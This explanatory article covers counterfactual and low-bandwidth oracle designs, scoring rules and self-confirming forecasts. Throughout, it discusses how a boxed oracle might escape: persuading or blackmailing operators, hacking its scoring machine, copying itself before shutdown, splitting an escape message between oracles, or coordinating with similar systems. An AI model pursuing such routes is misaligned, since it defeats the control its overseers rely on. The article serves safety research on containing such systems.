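# Counterfactual oracles: AI systems with explicit answers and reasoning unlike ours

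## Oracles, and why answering questions is not harmless

In research on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. The hope is that a system far more capable than any human adviser could still be useful this way, for example by forecasting prices or estimating the chance of a war, while people kept every decision for themselves. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a variant called the counterfactual oracle. Its operators hide a small random share of its answers from everyone and score only those, so the system's score doesn't depend on how its answers affect readers.

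The plain proposal is older and has no single inventor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, discussed it in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) as an idea that people kept reinventing. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then all at Oxford, analysed it at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and Armstrong summarised the case in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013).

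Yudkowsky mainly objected to the claim that a system that only answers questions would need no goals. He argued that finding a good answer among all possible replies is a demanding search. The system has to choose methods, gather information and reject nearly everything it could output, so it needs some standard to guide the search. A person who glances at a watch and says "half past seven" does not notice any goal, because they take their eyes, their habits and the well-made watch for granted. Yudkowsky thought that people carried this impression over to machines, and so imagined that question-answering could be separated from the powerful optimisation behind it. He also warned that a careless standard could go badly wrong, and pictured a universe full of tiny users asking tiny questions that take almost no effort to answer.

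He also rejected the obvious repair of giving the system a goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Every computer has other effects. A spinning hard drive, for example, exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. A system with an infinite penalty for side effects would therefore incur the penalty whatever it did, so the penalty could not guide its behaviour.

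Armstrong granted that confinement alone does not make a superintelligent system safe. He still thought oracles worth pursuing, partly because a physical box removes many routes of escape and a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but he argued that they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

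That agreement is narrower than it seems, because somebody still has to define the terms. Armstrong's own paper shows that this is awkward, since a rule about "the oracle" would have to cover the physical machine, copies of its code, slightly modified copies, and any collection of programs that together behave as the original would. Yudkowsky said that building an oracle that behaved like the simple picture in its supporters' heads was itself a large alignment problem, but he never said that nobody could build one. The two positions are closer than they first look, and one can read the counterfactual oracle as an attempt to avoid the problem of definitions by changing the system's incentives.

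People no longer discuss the proposal only in the abstract. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, count generative models, which include today's chatbots, as types of oracle. Two papers from June 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, deal with the "Scientist AI", a recent programme for building systems that predict and never act.

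### Persuasion

An oracle in a perfect box can affect the world only through its answers, but Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that those answers are themselves a problem. The oracle might flatter, bribe or blackmail its users, or give them advice whose consequences lead to its release. Armstrong's earlier paper adds the case of a brilliant technical design with a flaw nobody can detect.

Nobody knows how to estimate how likely this is, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst. In their model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least one would eventually cause people to set the oracle free, which carries the highest reward available. Any system that is good at maximising its reward will pick that output. The model is an assumption and provides no evidence that real systems would try to escape. It is useful because a design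 that stays safe under such assumptions should stay safe under milder ones.

For years there was little evidence on whether words alone could achieve this. Yudkowsky ran informal experiments in which he played a boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive ten dollars for refusing to let him out. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he talked his way out in three of five attempts. The evidence about persuasion in general is now much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The AI systems persuaded more reliably than expert humans, including world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their own issues, researched in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. An AI was also more than three times as effective as professional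 canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

These experiments measure ability in a contest of persuasion. They do not show that a system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts would start to persuade anyone. They are relevant to the form an oracle's answers should take, because the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could deploy quickly. After coaching, expert humans could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. An oracle that returns a single number has much less opportunity to influence its reader than one that returns ten pages of argument.

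### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a single number can change the world without any attempt to persuade or any false statement. Suppose an oracle has a long record of accurate forecasts, and its operators publish its prediction for a company's shares, which trade at £100. The oracle forecasts £80 by Friday, holders sell, buyers wait, and on Friday the price is £80. Had it forecast £120, buyers might have rushed in and raised the price to £120. Rubi and Johannes use the stock market to make the point that a trusted oracle can have several valid predictions to choose from, and that its choice helps determine what happens.

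The £80 forecast is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because people read it and react to it. It is also a fixed point, which is any prediction that remains accurate after the world has reacted to it. A forecast of tomorrow's eclipse is a fixed point too, because the moon does not react to forecasts, but it is not self-confirming. Many forecasts are not fixed points. For example, a teacher warns a student that she will fail an exam, so the student studies harder and passes.

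One question can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that figure. A published probability of 10% makes the true probability 10%, and the same holds for 60% and 90%. Other figures become inaccurate once published. If the newspaper printed 30%, the true probability would settle near 25%.

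Suppose the AI's score depends on how close its forecast comes to the outcome. A forecast of 60% is honest but will often be far off, since runs then happen only somewhat more often than not. At 10% or 90% the expected error is much smaller. An ordinary measure such as squared error therefore favours both of these over 60% and scores them equally, even though the bank almost certainly survives at 10% and almost certainly collapses at 90%.

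One could ask the oracle to pick whichever fixed point is better for people. Rubi and Johannes point out that this brings back the problem oracles were meant to avoid, since the system would need a correct idea of what is good for people. Without one, an oracle that takes account of its own influence has a reason to prefer predictable outcomes. Predictability is a poor guide to welfare, since a bankrupt company's shares, for example, are very easy to forecast. Rubi and Johannes add that because human life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under hostile control.

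It is uncertain how far a real system would go in that direction. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, the danger depends on how strongly the strange predictions confirm themselves compared with the mundane ones, and on whether the AI can search well enough to find them. The essay gives no estimate of the first, saying only that it is very hard to tell. The worry does not apply if the oracle is consequence-blind, meaning that it chooses an answer without regard to the answer's effects on the world. However, a correct forecast is not enough to show whether an oracle is consequence-blind.

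The standard scoring method, a proper scoring rule, does not solve this problem, because it is guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only when they do not affect the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true expectation. Suppose a weather forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her penalty equals the squared error. Since her forecast does not affect the weather, she does best on average by saying 70%, not a higher or lower number.

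Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a share price will fall this week, and the true probability is 30% plus half of whatever the oracle publishes. The only fixed point, where the published and true probabilities match, is 60%, since 30% plus half of 60% is 60%. Counting a fall as one and no fall as zero, the expected squared error there is 0.24. If the oracle publishes 100% instead, the true probability rises to 80% and the expected squared error drops to 0.20. The oracle gets a better score by publishing a figure higher than its own estimate, because the announcement frightens enough shareholders to make the outcome easier to predict.

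Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the honest report is the only best report), there are situations with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as certainty. In their toy simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. The proofs assume that the forecaster knows how the world will react to each possible forecast, which is a strong assumption for present systems but a natural one for the superhuman oracles the proposal is meant for.

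The period over which the score counts also matters. An episode is one question, its answer and its scoring, and nothing that happens afterwards should make any difference to the oracle. If the score instead added up over many questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that together led to its release. Short episodes prevent such plans, but they do not solve the share price problem, because the forecast, the selling and the score all fall within the same week.

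Users cannot protect themselves by ignoring the forecast either. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* observes that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to change what they do. An answer with no influence would be worthless to them. The counterfactual oracle therefore leaves the influence in place and tries to remove the oracle's reason to exploit it.

### Clear answers and unfamiliar reasoning

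All of this can happen even when every answer is plain. "The shares will close at £80 on Friday" is an explicit answer, meaning it has a fixed form (a number, a probability, a text) that somebody can compare with an outcome. It is also understandable, since any reader knows what it claims. But it doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Reasoning is inspectable only when a person can read and check the actual steps that produced an answer.

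A system can easily have one of these properties without the other, though people often treat them as the same. A program of forty thousand lines is an explicit answer because its users can run it and test the output, though perhaps nobody understands it. An oracle might also attach a paragraph of reasons to its £80 forecast. Readers could follow every sentence, but the paragraph would be another answer, and it might not describe the computation that led to £80. Checking whether it does requires tools for examining the model's internals.

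A chess engine can give a clear answer through a process that is nothing like human thought. If it recommends moving a rook to the seventh rank, any player can read the move, confirm that it is legal and play it. To find that move, a typical engine examines millions of positions, scores each one and chooses the line of play that holds up best against the strongest replies. A grandmaster instead considers a few candidate moves, guided by plans and remembered games. Players follow the engine's advice without retracing its search, and its results over many games justify that trust.

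Users could come to trust an oracle from its results in the same way, but chess is an unusually safe case because a move changes only the board and the rules determine who won. An oracle's forecasts can affect the world because people act on them, and their success is measured by a score that may not capture everything the operators wanted.

The process behind an oracle's answers may be stranger than an engine's search. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* says an AI's mind "may be completely alien to us", and mentions very large and exact working memories and multiple copies of a system that merge their conclusions. Readers who see a familiar sentence will tend to assume that familiar reasoning produced it. Yudkowsky criticised this habit when he described people using their own brains as unopened black boxes to predict other black boxes.

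Incentives are an attractive route to safety because we can reason about them without knowing how the oracle thinks. If manipulation earns no reward, that is true however alien the oracle's reasoning is. But the argument still assumes that the oracle internally pursues the score its designers chose. Armstrong identified this difficulty in 2013, when he noted that teaching an AI safe behaviour through rewards is much easier than writing out the goal in full, but that it is much harder to check afterwards what the training has produced. It is still an open question how much safety incentives and clear answers can provide when nobody reads the oracle's reasoning.

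## How a counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong published the central idea in 2015, as a precaution he thought every oracle should have by default. He proposed passing the oracle's output through a random process, so that the system would behave as though nobody would read its message. He stressed that this did not require a false belief. The oracle's model of the world would correctly show people reading most of its answers, but its goal would give those cases no weight.

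A year later, in *Three Oracle designs*, Armstrong (2016) announced a draft that called the system the Counterfactually Unread Agent and presented two other designs. He claimed that all three were safe if people followed the protocols, and that the unread agent would stay safe even if implemented slightly imperfectly. His 2017 paper with O'Rorke, revised in 2018, gave the system its present name and paired it with a different design, the low-bandwidth oracle. *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of that paper, describes the task as a cryptography-style problem in which Alice needs useful answers from her oracle without key information reaching an eavesdropper, Eve.

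### One episode

Suppose Alice wants to know how much profit a company will make this quarter. She asks the oracle, which returns a single number that is stored where nobody can see it. A random draw then determines whether the number is erased. Alice has set the chance of erasure at, say, one in a hundred, and the oracle can neither predict nor influence the draw.

Ninety-nine times in a hundred, there is no erasure. The oracle then receives a reward of zero whatever it answered, and Alice shuts it down. She opens the answer only after the shutdown, and can trade on it, publish it or ignore it.

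In the remaining case, nobody reads the answer. When the company reports its profit, an automatic system compares that figure with the stored number, scores the oracle and ends the episode. Alice learns that an erasure happened, but not what the oracle said.

The draw has to be unpredictable for the answers to be useful. If the oracle could predict that Alice would read a particular answer, every possible output would get zero reward, so the reward wouldn't favour a careful forecast over nonsense. Because the oracle has to answer before the draw and can't predict the result, its best policy is to treat every question as one that might be scored, including those whose answers Alice ends up reading.

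The protocol forbids Alice from asking the same question again after an erasure, though she will be tempted to. If she read the second answer, she would be acting on a forecast in the world where the first answer was supposed to have no readers. Someone commenting on *Oracle paper* suggested avoiding the ban by having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that if one erasure has probability ε, n in a row have probability ε^n, and that Alice would probably be very frustrated in the world where this happens. With a one in a hundred chance of erasure and three attempts, the oracle would be basing its forecasts on a world that has a one in a million chance of occurring. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban.

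### Why escaping earns nothing

Armstrong and O'Rorke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's output, F is the figure that turns out to be correct, and S is a score for accuracy. E is the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the oracle chooses the output that, in the pessimistic model, would persuade people to free it. If there is no erasure, its reward is set to zero and its episode ends before Alice opens the message. She may then release the oracle, which could be a disaster for her, but this happens too late to affect its reward. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the message, and the scoring system compares it with the company's profit. The message scores badly because it is a poor forecast. A sensible estimate would also earn zero without an erasure but would score better with one, so an oracle that maximises its reward,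 R, gives the estimate.

However, the dangerous output is still on the list and would work if Alice read it. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles* (2019), an online discussion of the design, one participant worried that an oracle might produce an escape message by chance while it was still learning by trial and error. Another answered that the reward gives the oracle no incentive to produce such a message, and that the chance of producing one at random is infinitesimal. This is a good answer for long texts, since nearly all random strings are gibberish. If the output is a single number, a random choice could easily produce any value, but it's hard to see how reading one number could persuade anyone to do anything.

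Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, reach the same conclusion by drawing the situation as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and one point represents the agent's reward. They prove that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward (after removing any observations that are no use to the agent). With an ordinary oracle, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, since the world determines whether the answer was correct. The oracle therefore has an incentive to influence the world through its answer.

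A biased coin toss puts the counterfactual oracle in either read mode or reward mode. In read mode, the reward is always zero, so no arrows lead into it in a causal diagram. The answer can change the world, but the oracle gains nothing from the change. In reward mode, people don't see the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle would still score better in a more predictable world, but it has no way to make the world more predictable.

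Their version gives the oracle +1 for a correct answer in reward mode and −1 for a wrong one. An oracle that expected to be wrong would therefore prefer read mode, where its reward is always zero. That preference is harmless as long as the oracle can't influence the coin, which is another reason to use a source of randomness that its output can't affect.

### Why the best answer is an honest one

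Removing the reward for manipulation is easy, since a reward of zero for everything would do it. But an oracle with that reward would have no reason to answer well either. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore use a proper scoring rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

where g is a strictly convex function, meaning a curve that always bends upwards, and g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o.

Let m be the profit the oracle expects if there is an erasure, which the paper writes as E(F|E). (The E outside the brackets means "expected value" and the one inside means "erasure".) The cases in which Alice reads the answer contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

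P(E) × [g(o) + (m − o) × g′(o)]

P(E), the probability of an erasure, doesn't depend on the oracle's output. It reduces the expected reward without changing which output is best, so only the part in square brackets determines the choice.

The expression in brackets is the height, at m, of the straight line that touches the curve g at o. Because g always bends upwards, it lies above this line everywhere except at o. The line's height at m is therefore less than g(m) unless o = m. So the oracle gets the highest expected score by choosing o = m, which is its honest expectation.

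If the curve is g(o) = o², for example, the score is 2oF − o², which equals F² minus the squared error. If the oracle thinks that profits of 5 and 7 are equally likely, m is 6. Its expected score is then 36 if it answers 6, 35 if it answers 5, and 32 if it answers 8.

All this assumes that m stays fixed while the oracle considers different values of o. An erasure guarantees this, because a number that nobody reads can't change the company's profit. When m is fixed, a small increase in o changes the expected score at the rate (m − o) × g″(o), where g″ measures how sharply the curve bends. This rate is positive when o is below m and negative when o is above it, so the expected score is highest when o equals m. Without the erasure, people read the forecast, so m depends on o and the rate gains an extra term, m′(o) × g′(o), where m′(o) measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome.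 At a fixed point the original term is zero, because the forecast matches the expected outcome. The extra term usually isn't zero, so the oracle can still raise its expected score by moving away from the accurate forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forecasts of probabilities. It explains their finding that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, because the extra term would have to vanish by coincidence. They also prove an upper limit on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. The limit is the strength of the forecast's influence, times the steepness of the curve, divided by how sharply the curve bends, so it is zero when the influence is zero. They then look for scoring rules that keep the error small when people do read the forecast, and show that this works for yes-or-no questions but not for questions with more than two possible outcomes.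 Erasure works for both kinds of question because it removes the influence.

A theorem explains the score's odd-looking form. Gneiting (2009) presents the theorem in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* and credits it to the statistician Leonard Savage. Under weak conditions, a penalty for forecasting errors is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean if, and only if, the penalty is built from a convex function in this way. Armstrong and O'Rorke's score is that penalty with the sign reversed, plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

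Other reasonable-looking scores reward different answers. If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is the median, the value for which neither a higher nor a lower outcome has more than a 50% chance. If a company has a 60% chance of making nothing and a 40% chance of making 10, its expected profit is 4, but an oracle with this penalty would answer 0.

Gneiting shows how misleading this can be with a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knows exactly how the values arise and always forecasts the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. The pessimist's forecasts are slightly closer to the outcomes by average distance (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician's have a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61). An oracle's designers have to decide what they want it to report before they choose a score, because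 a capable oracle will report whatever the score rewards.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the design in a small simulation with 26 fictional companies. Each company has a base profit, which it earns if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, tiny by any modern standard, and its task is to predict each company's profit. Publishing a forecast changes the result, as it might if investors put money into companies with good prospects and took it out of the others:

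profit after publication = 70% of base profit + 60% of the forecast

As the network trained, its error on erased episodes fell to zero because it had learned every company's base profit. Its error on published episodes stayed above zero because publication moved the profit away from the forecast.

The example of a company with a base profit of 6 shows how this works. The figures below come from applying the paper's formula, not from measurements in the experiment.

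| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 0.6 |

The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which is what the company would earn if nobody saw a forecast. Alice publishes the 6, investors respond, and the company makes 7.8. The self-confirming forecast is 10.5. An oracle that maximized the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose 10.5. A forecaster who repeated the last result each time would gradually approach 10.5 too, forecasting 6, then 7.8, then 8.88, and so on.

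The convex score, 2oF − o², relies on the forecast staying secret. Suppose Alice used it on published forecasts of this company. The accurate forecast of 10.5 would score 110.25. A forecast of 20 would raise the profit to 16.2 and miss it by 3.8, yet it would score 248. Higher forecasts would score higher still, without limit, because the score equals F² minus the squared error, and a published forecast can push F up. In an erased episode nobody reads the forecast, so the oracle can't influence F and the score encourages honesty.

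The experiment confirms the algebra and shows that an ordinary small network can learn the behaviour. It is weak evidence about the systems that worry Armstrong and O'Rorke, because they wrote the world's reaction into the simulation, and a network with 128 hidden units that outputs profit figures cannot persuade anyone or interfere with its scoring. The self-confirming forecast is also not obviously bad here, since the company earns more, but a self-confirming forecast of bankruptcy would be.

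The method causes the error of 1.8. Alice can easily correct it here because she knows the formula and can work out that publishing 6 will produce 7.8. If she only wants to know which companies will do best, she needn't correct anything, because publishing the oracle's forecasts raises every profit by 30% and leaves the companies in the same order. Real markets are less regular, and nobody is given the formula. One participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* could only hope that these accidental effects will be small when the oracle isn't optimizing for them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* makes the more basic objection that anyone who asks the question already knows they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes otherwise describes the wrong world. Designers could choose other imagined worlds besides the one in which nobody reads the answer.

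### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation needs a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. A machine reads the erased answers that people don't, and a critic in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* asked how anyone would secure that machine against a superintelligence. The oracle might alter the machine so that it always reported a match, or use it to escape confinement. The operators would have trouble noticing, since they have promised not to look at the answer.

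Another participant suggested that the machine should only take the correct figure from a source the output can't affect and calculate how far the output is from it. This sounds achievable for a profit forecast, because the scoring program could be a few lines of code that treat the output as a number and reject anything else. It is harder when the answer is a long text, because a program that can judge text is more complicated and offers more to exploit.

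The shutdown also has to work, and it has to happen before anyone reads the answer. The same critic pointed out that the oracle needs some time to think, and that a sufficiently intelligent one could use that time to copy itself elsewhere. Another participant thought the shutdown was unnecessary, since it is only a roundabout way of making the oracle care about its current reward, and designers could write that into the reward directly. Both are partly right, because an oracle that cares only about the present episode has no use for a copy that will outlive it, but if it cares about anything later, even a well-timed shutdown offers little protection.

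That makes the restriction to one episode the most important premise. Armstrong (2019) stated it explicitly in *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, along with a rule that nobody asks the oracle anything else before the episode ends.

People commenting on *Oracle paper* had already questioned Armstrong about the restriction. One imagined being the oracle and answering every question with the escape message. However often erasures happened, Alice would eventually read the message, and the oracle would collect its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that this plan requires caring about the long term, which an oracle with an episodic reward doesn't do. The commenter asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well. He answered that designers choose the oracle's reward, so they can, at least in theory, define it to cover only one episode. This is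 a fair answer about the reward itself, but it leaves open whether a trained system would end up pursuing that reward.

Another commenter found a gap that remains even if the oracle cares only about the present episode. Suppose many similar oracles exist and tend to reason alike. An oracle that chose an escape message could take its choice as evidence that others had already chosen the same one. One of them might then already be free, and it might release this oracle just before shutdown. Choosing the message would raise the oracle's estimate of its chances of release without causing any of this. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would ignore this evidence. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams effectively assume such an agent, and the derivation needs the same assumption. If the oracle treats its output as evidence about the world, its expectation m can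 shift with o even though nobody reads o.

The critic in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* concluded that the design depends on out-engineering a superintelligence, and that its builders would probably forget some corner case. Another participant replied that this is true of AI safety as a whole. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make the corner cases less likely. Everitt and colleagues can rule out an incentive only if their graph includes every real connection between the answer, the world and the reward. The graph would be missing a connection if, for example, the oracle could hack the machine that scores it, or an employee peeked at erased answers.

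### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design in Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, doesn't use erasures. It chooses from a limited set of permitted answers, and its operators read the answer before they score it. Its safety comes from how little it can say. Five bits of output, for example, allow only 32 answers, which leaves little room for a persuasive message. But its score still depends on a world that its answer has influenced, so unlike the counterfactual oracle, it has an incentive to make self-confirming predictions. Splitting a longer answer between oracles is also risky. Alice could get a ten-bit answer by asking one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. If she can't check the first half until she has the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if it led to their release. Armstrong and O'Rorke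 therefore recommend the design for questions that Alice can break into small parts, checking each answer before she asks for the next.

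## Which imagined world the oracle predicts

Designers could ask an oracle to predict worlds other than the one where nobody reads its answer. Their choice affects how useful the forecast is and how much influence the oracle keeps. Rubi and Johannes compare the unread world with three alternatives: a world without this oracle, a world where no oracle can exist, and a world where a much simpler predictor answers in the oracle's place.

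### Four imagined worlds

Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle how many people will need a hospital bed for flu this winter. If the ministry reads a high figure, it will buy more vaccine, and the figure will turn out to be too high.

In one imagined world, the oracle's answer is hidden and the ministry gets a blank. This world differs from ours only by the missing number, and operators can create it whenever they like by withholding answers at random. Training is slow and expensive because the system learns nothing from the answers people read. The oracle can also still influence the outcome it predicts. Even if officials are banned from repeating the question, they can rephrase it or ask how much vaccine the country will use. The reply may reveal most of the hidden answer, and the oracle is then scored on a winter that its other answers have changed.

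In a world where this oracle doesn't exist, the ministry still wants a forecast, so it has a good reason to build another. The influence the designers removed could return through the replacement. Records from before the oracle was built describe a world without it, but they contain no cases in which its predictions changed anything. Rubi and Johannes therefore think it is unclear how a system trained on such records would behave once people started to act on its answers.

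If oracles are impossible in the imagined world, nobody there can build a replacement, but the forecast moves much further from reality. Rubi and Johannes suggest that a world without AI might still produce useful research on AI alignment, though not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also hard to decide what the ban should cover. Trading programs can make their own predictions come true, and people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine. A narrow ban would leave some of these predictors in place, while a broad one might remove the ministry's epidemiologists. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict this world either, because operators can't randomly arrange for a question to be settled in a world where oracles are impossible.

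A reader of their essay proposed a milder version in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, as if by a law of nature. The ministry would then gain nothing by building a second oracle, and the world would otherwise look more like ours. This world would be just as hard to create for training.

Operators could instead describe the imagined world in the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that someone deletes the output immediately. The assumption must be consistent with the system's training data. Otherwise, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. For example, assuming a law of nature that prevents people from reading an oracle's output might contradict the data.

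The remaining option is to imagine the ministry receiving a figure from a simple fixed rule, such as last winter's total. People in this world have a forecast to act on, as they do in ours, but the oracle doesn't control it. This can reduce the error, as with the fictional company from Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment. The company earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, and otherwise 4.2 plus 60% of the published figure. If the rule always gives 8, the company in the imagined world earns 9, so the oracle forecasts 9. When Alice publishes that forecast, the company earns 9.6, an error of 0.6, compared with 1.8 when the oracle predicts the unread world. But a bad rule can make the forecast worse. If the rule gives 20, the oracle forecasts 16.2 and the company earns 13.92, an error of nearly 2.3.

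Rubi and Johannes think that specifying the simple predictor could be quite easy, as long as the oracle cannot influence the choice. Operators could probably train this version by adapting erasure. At random times they would show people the simple predictor's figure, hide the oracle's answer and score that answer against the outcome. They would have to keep the switch secret, because people who noticed it would give the figure less weight.

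### Twin networks and blank screens

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the hidden answer with a twin network, a causal diagram that places the real world beside an imagined copy. The twin network keeps the ordinary oracle's arrow from the answer to the real world, because people read the answer and react to it. But the reward now depends on the state of the imagined copy, where nobody has read the answer. The answer still affects the reward directly, since a forecast has to be compared with an outcome. It can no longer affect the reward by changing real events, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

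This diagram describes the oracle's goal, whereas the earlier diagram with a biased coin describes a way to train it. The difference matters because nobody can observe the same winter both with and without the ministry reading the forecast. Training solves this by occasionally erasing the forecast before anyone reads it, so that the imagined world actually happens.

The oracle in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) simulates the erasures instead of carrying them out, so Alice never has to lose an answer. It first learns a model of the real world from its observations. It then makes an edited copy of that model, called the planning world, in which people see a blank screen whatever answer the oracle chooses. The oracle finds the answer that best predicts events in the planning world and displays that answer on a real screen.

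But the oracle must now predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and its records include no such cases. Holtman notes that actually erasing answers would supply the missing observations, as a kind of exploration. He also suggests using records of how people behaved after the oracle answered unrelated questions. If last March's answer was about wheat prices, it gave hospital managers no information about flu, so their behaviour that month shows roughly what they do without a flu forecast. This approach makes better use of the data, but the forecast then depends on how well the learned model extends to a situation that is missing from its data.

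Holtman also gives a good reason for wanting forecasts of a world where no one reads them. People ask an oracle about future dangers because they hope to prevent them. A forecast of 40,000 hospital admissions is most useful if it leads the ministry to act and fewer people are admitted as a result.

### Consequence-blindness

An oracle can predict an imagined world and still take the real one into account. Rubi and Johannes give the example of someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the question is about fiction, but may choose the answer that will impress the friends. An oracle could similarly forecast an imagined winter while choosing a figure that would influence the ministry.

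Such an oracle would not be consequence-blind by Rubi and Johannes's full definition. A consequence-blind oracle ignores both the effects of its prediction and any evidence the prediction provides, such as evidence about the choices of similar systems elsewhere.

An oracle can also be consequence-blind while predicting the real world. It might accurately model the machine it runs on, and the people who read that machine's output, without connecting the machine to its own choice of answer. To forecast the winter, it would have to forecast the machine's output, which means modelling a machine that is modelling a machine, and so on. This regress might end at a fixed point, but the oracle wouldn't have chosen that point to make the world more predictable. If the oracle replaced the modelled output with a fixed guess, the regress would stop immediately. It would then be predicting something very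 close to the world with a simple predictor, and Rubi and Johannes admit that the boundary between the two ideas is blurred.

They conclude that predicting a counterfactual makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind. If the oracle forecasts an imagined world but uses the forecast to steer the real one, it is no safer. If it ignores the real world but can influence the imagined one, it may still distort its answer to make the imagined world more predictable, and real people will read that distorted answer. The danger disappears only when the oracle can't affect the imagined world and is unaware of the real one, which makes it consequence-blind.

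The argument is persuasive, but the last condition is stricter than necessary. Armstrong's oracle has information about its readers, but its objective gives it no reason to steer them. The argument does show that choosing a good imagined world isn't enough. If an oracle's objective also favored getting easier questions next month, it could try to get them by distorting its forecast, even when the forecast describes a winter in which nobody reads it.

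One later attempt to define the property mathematically is consequence-invariance, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The definition uses operations that shuffle possible futures, including everything that deploying the predictor could cause. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ for every such shuffle σ, meaning that swapping one set of consequences for another leaves Q unchanged. A predictor that always gives the same answer meets this condition, so consequence-invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. The paper doesn't offer it as a practical test for a system whose internals are hidden, because proving a violation requires finding a shuffle that moves the relevant events.

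### Changing the goal or changing the belief

Designers could change either an oracle's goal or its beliefs to make it predict a world in which no one reads its prediction. With a counterfactual objective, as in Armstrong's design, the oracle understands the real world, but its score depends on what happens in the world where the prediction goes unread. With a counterfactual belief, it thinks it is predicting the real world and doesn't know that anyone will read the prediction.

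The objective is much easier to build, since erasure already provides a training method. To instil the belief, engineers would have to find and remove whatever represents the system's knowledge of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never work out the truth. Rubi and Johannes point out that a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough of a clue. They still prefer the belief in principle, because it is easier to prevent harm from a system that doesn't realise it can affect the world. They also worry that an oracle with a counterfactual objective might model the imagined world as simpler than it would really be, since nobody can check most of its predictions about that world against an outcome.

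*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) takes the belief to its extreme, with an oracle that is certain nothing it does can affect the world or its own internal state. Suppose it accidentally takes over computers around the world while working on a hard calculation, and they send back the result. It can't conclude that it caused this, so it looks for another explanation, probably that a similar AI exists out there. It has no motive to take over the computers again, because it expects its own attempts to achieve nothing.

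SilentCal's design would guard against a danger that Armstrong's doesn't. Armstrong's reward depends on the answer the oracle gives and doesn't limit how the oracle finds it. An oracle with a counterfactual objective could still seize computers if they helped it to forecast more accurately a winter in which nobody reads its answer. However, SilentCal conceded that the false belief wouldn't prevent self-confirming predictions. The oracle would see an AI much like itself publishing forecasts, and would account for their effects in its own. It would therefore need a separate safeguard for its answers.

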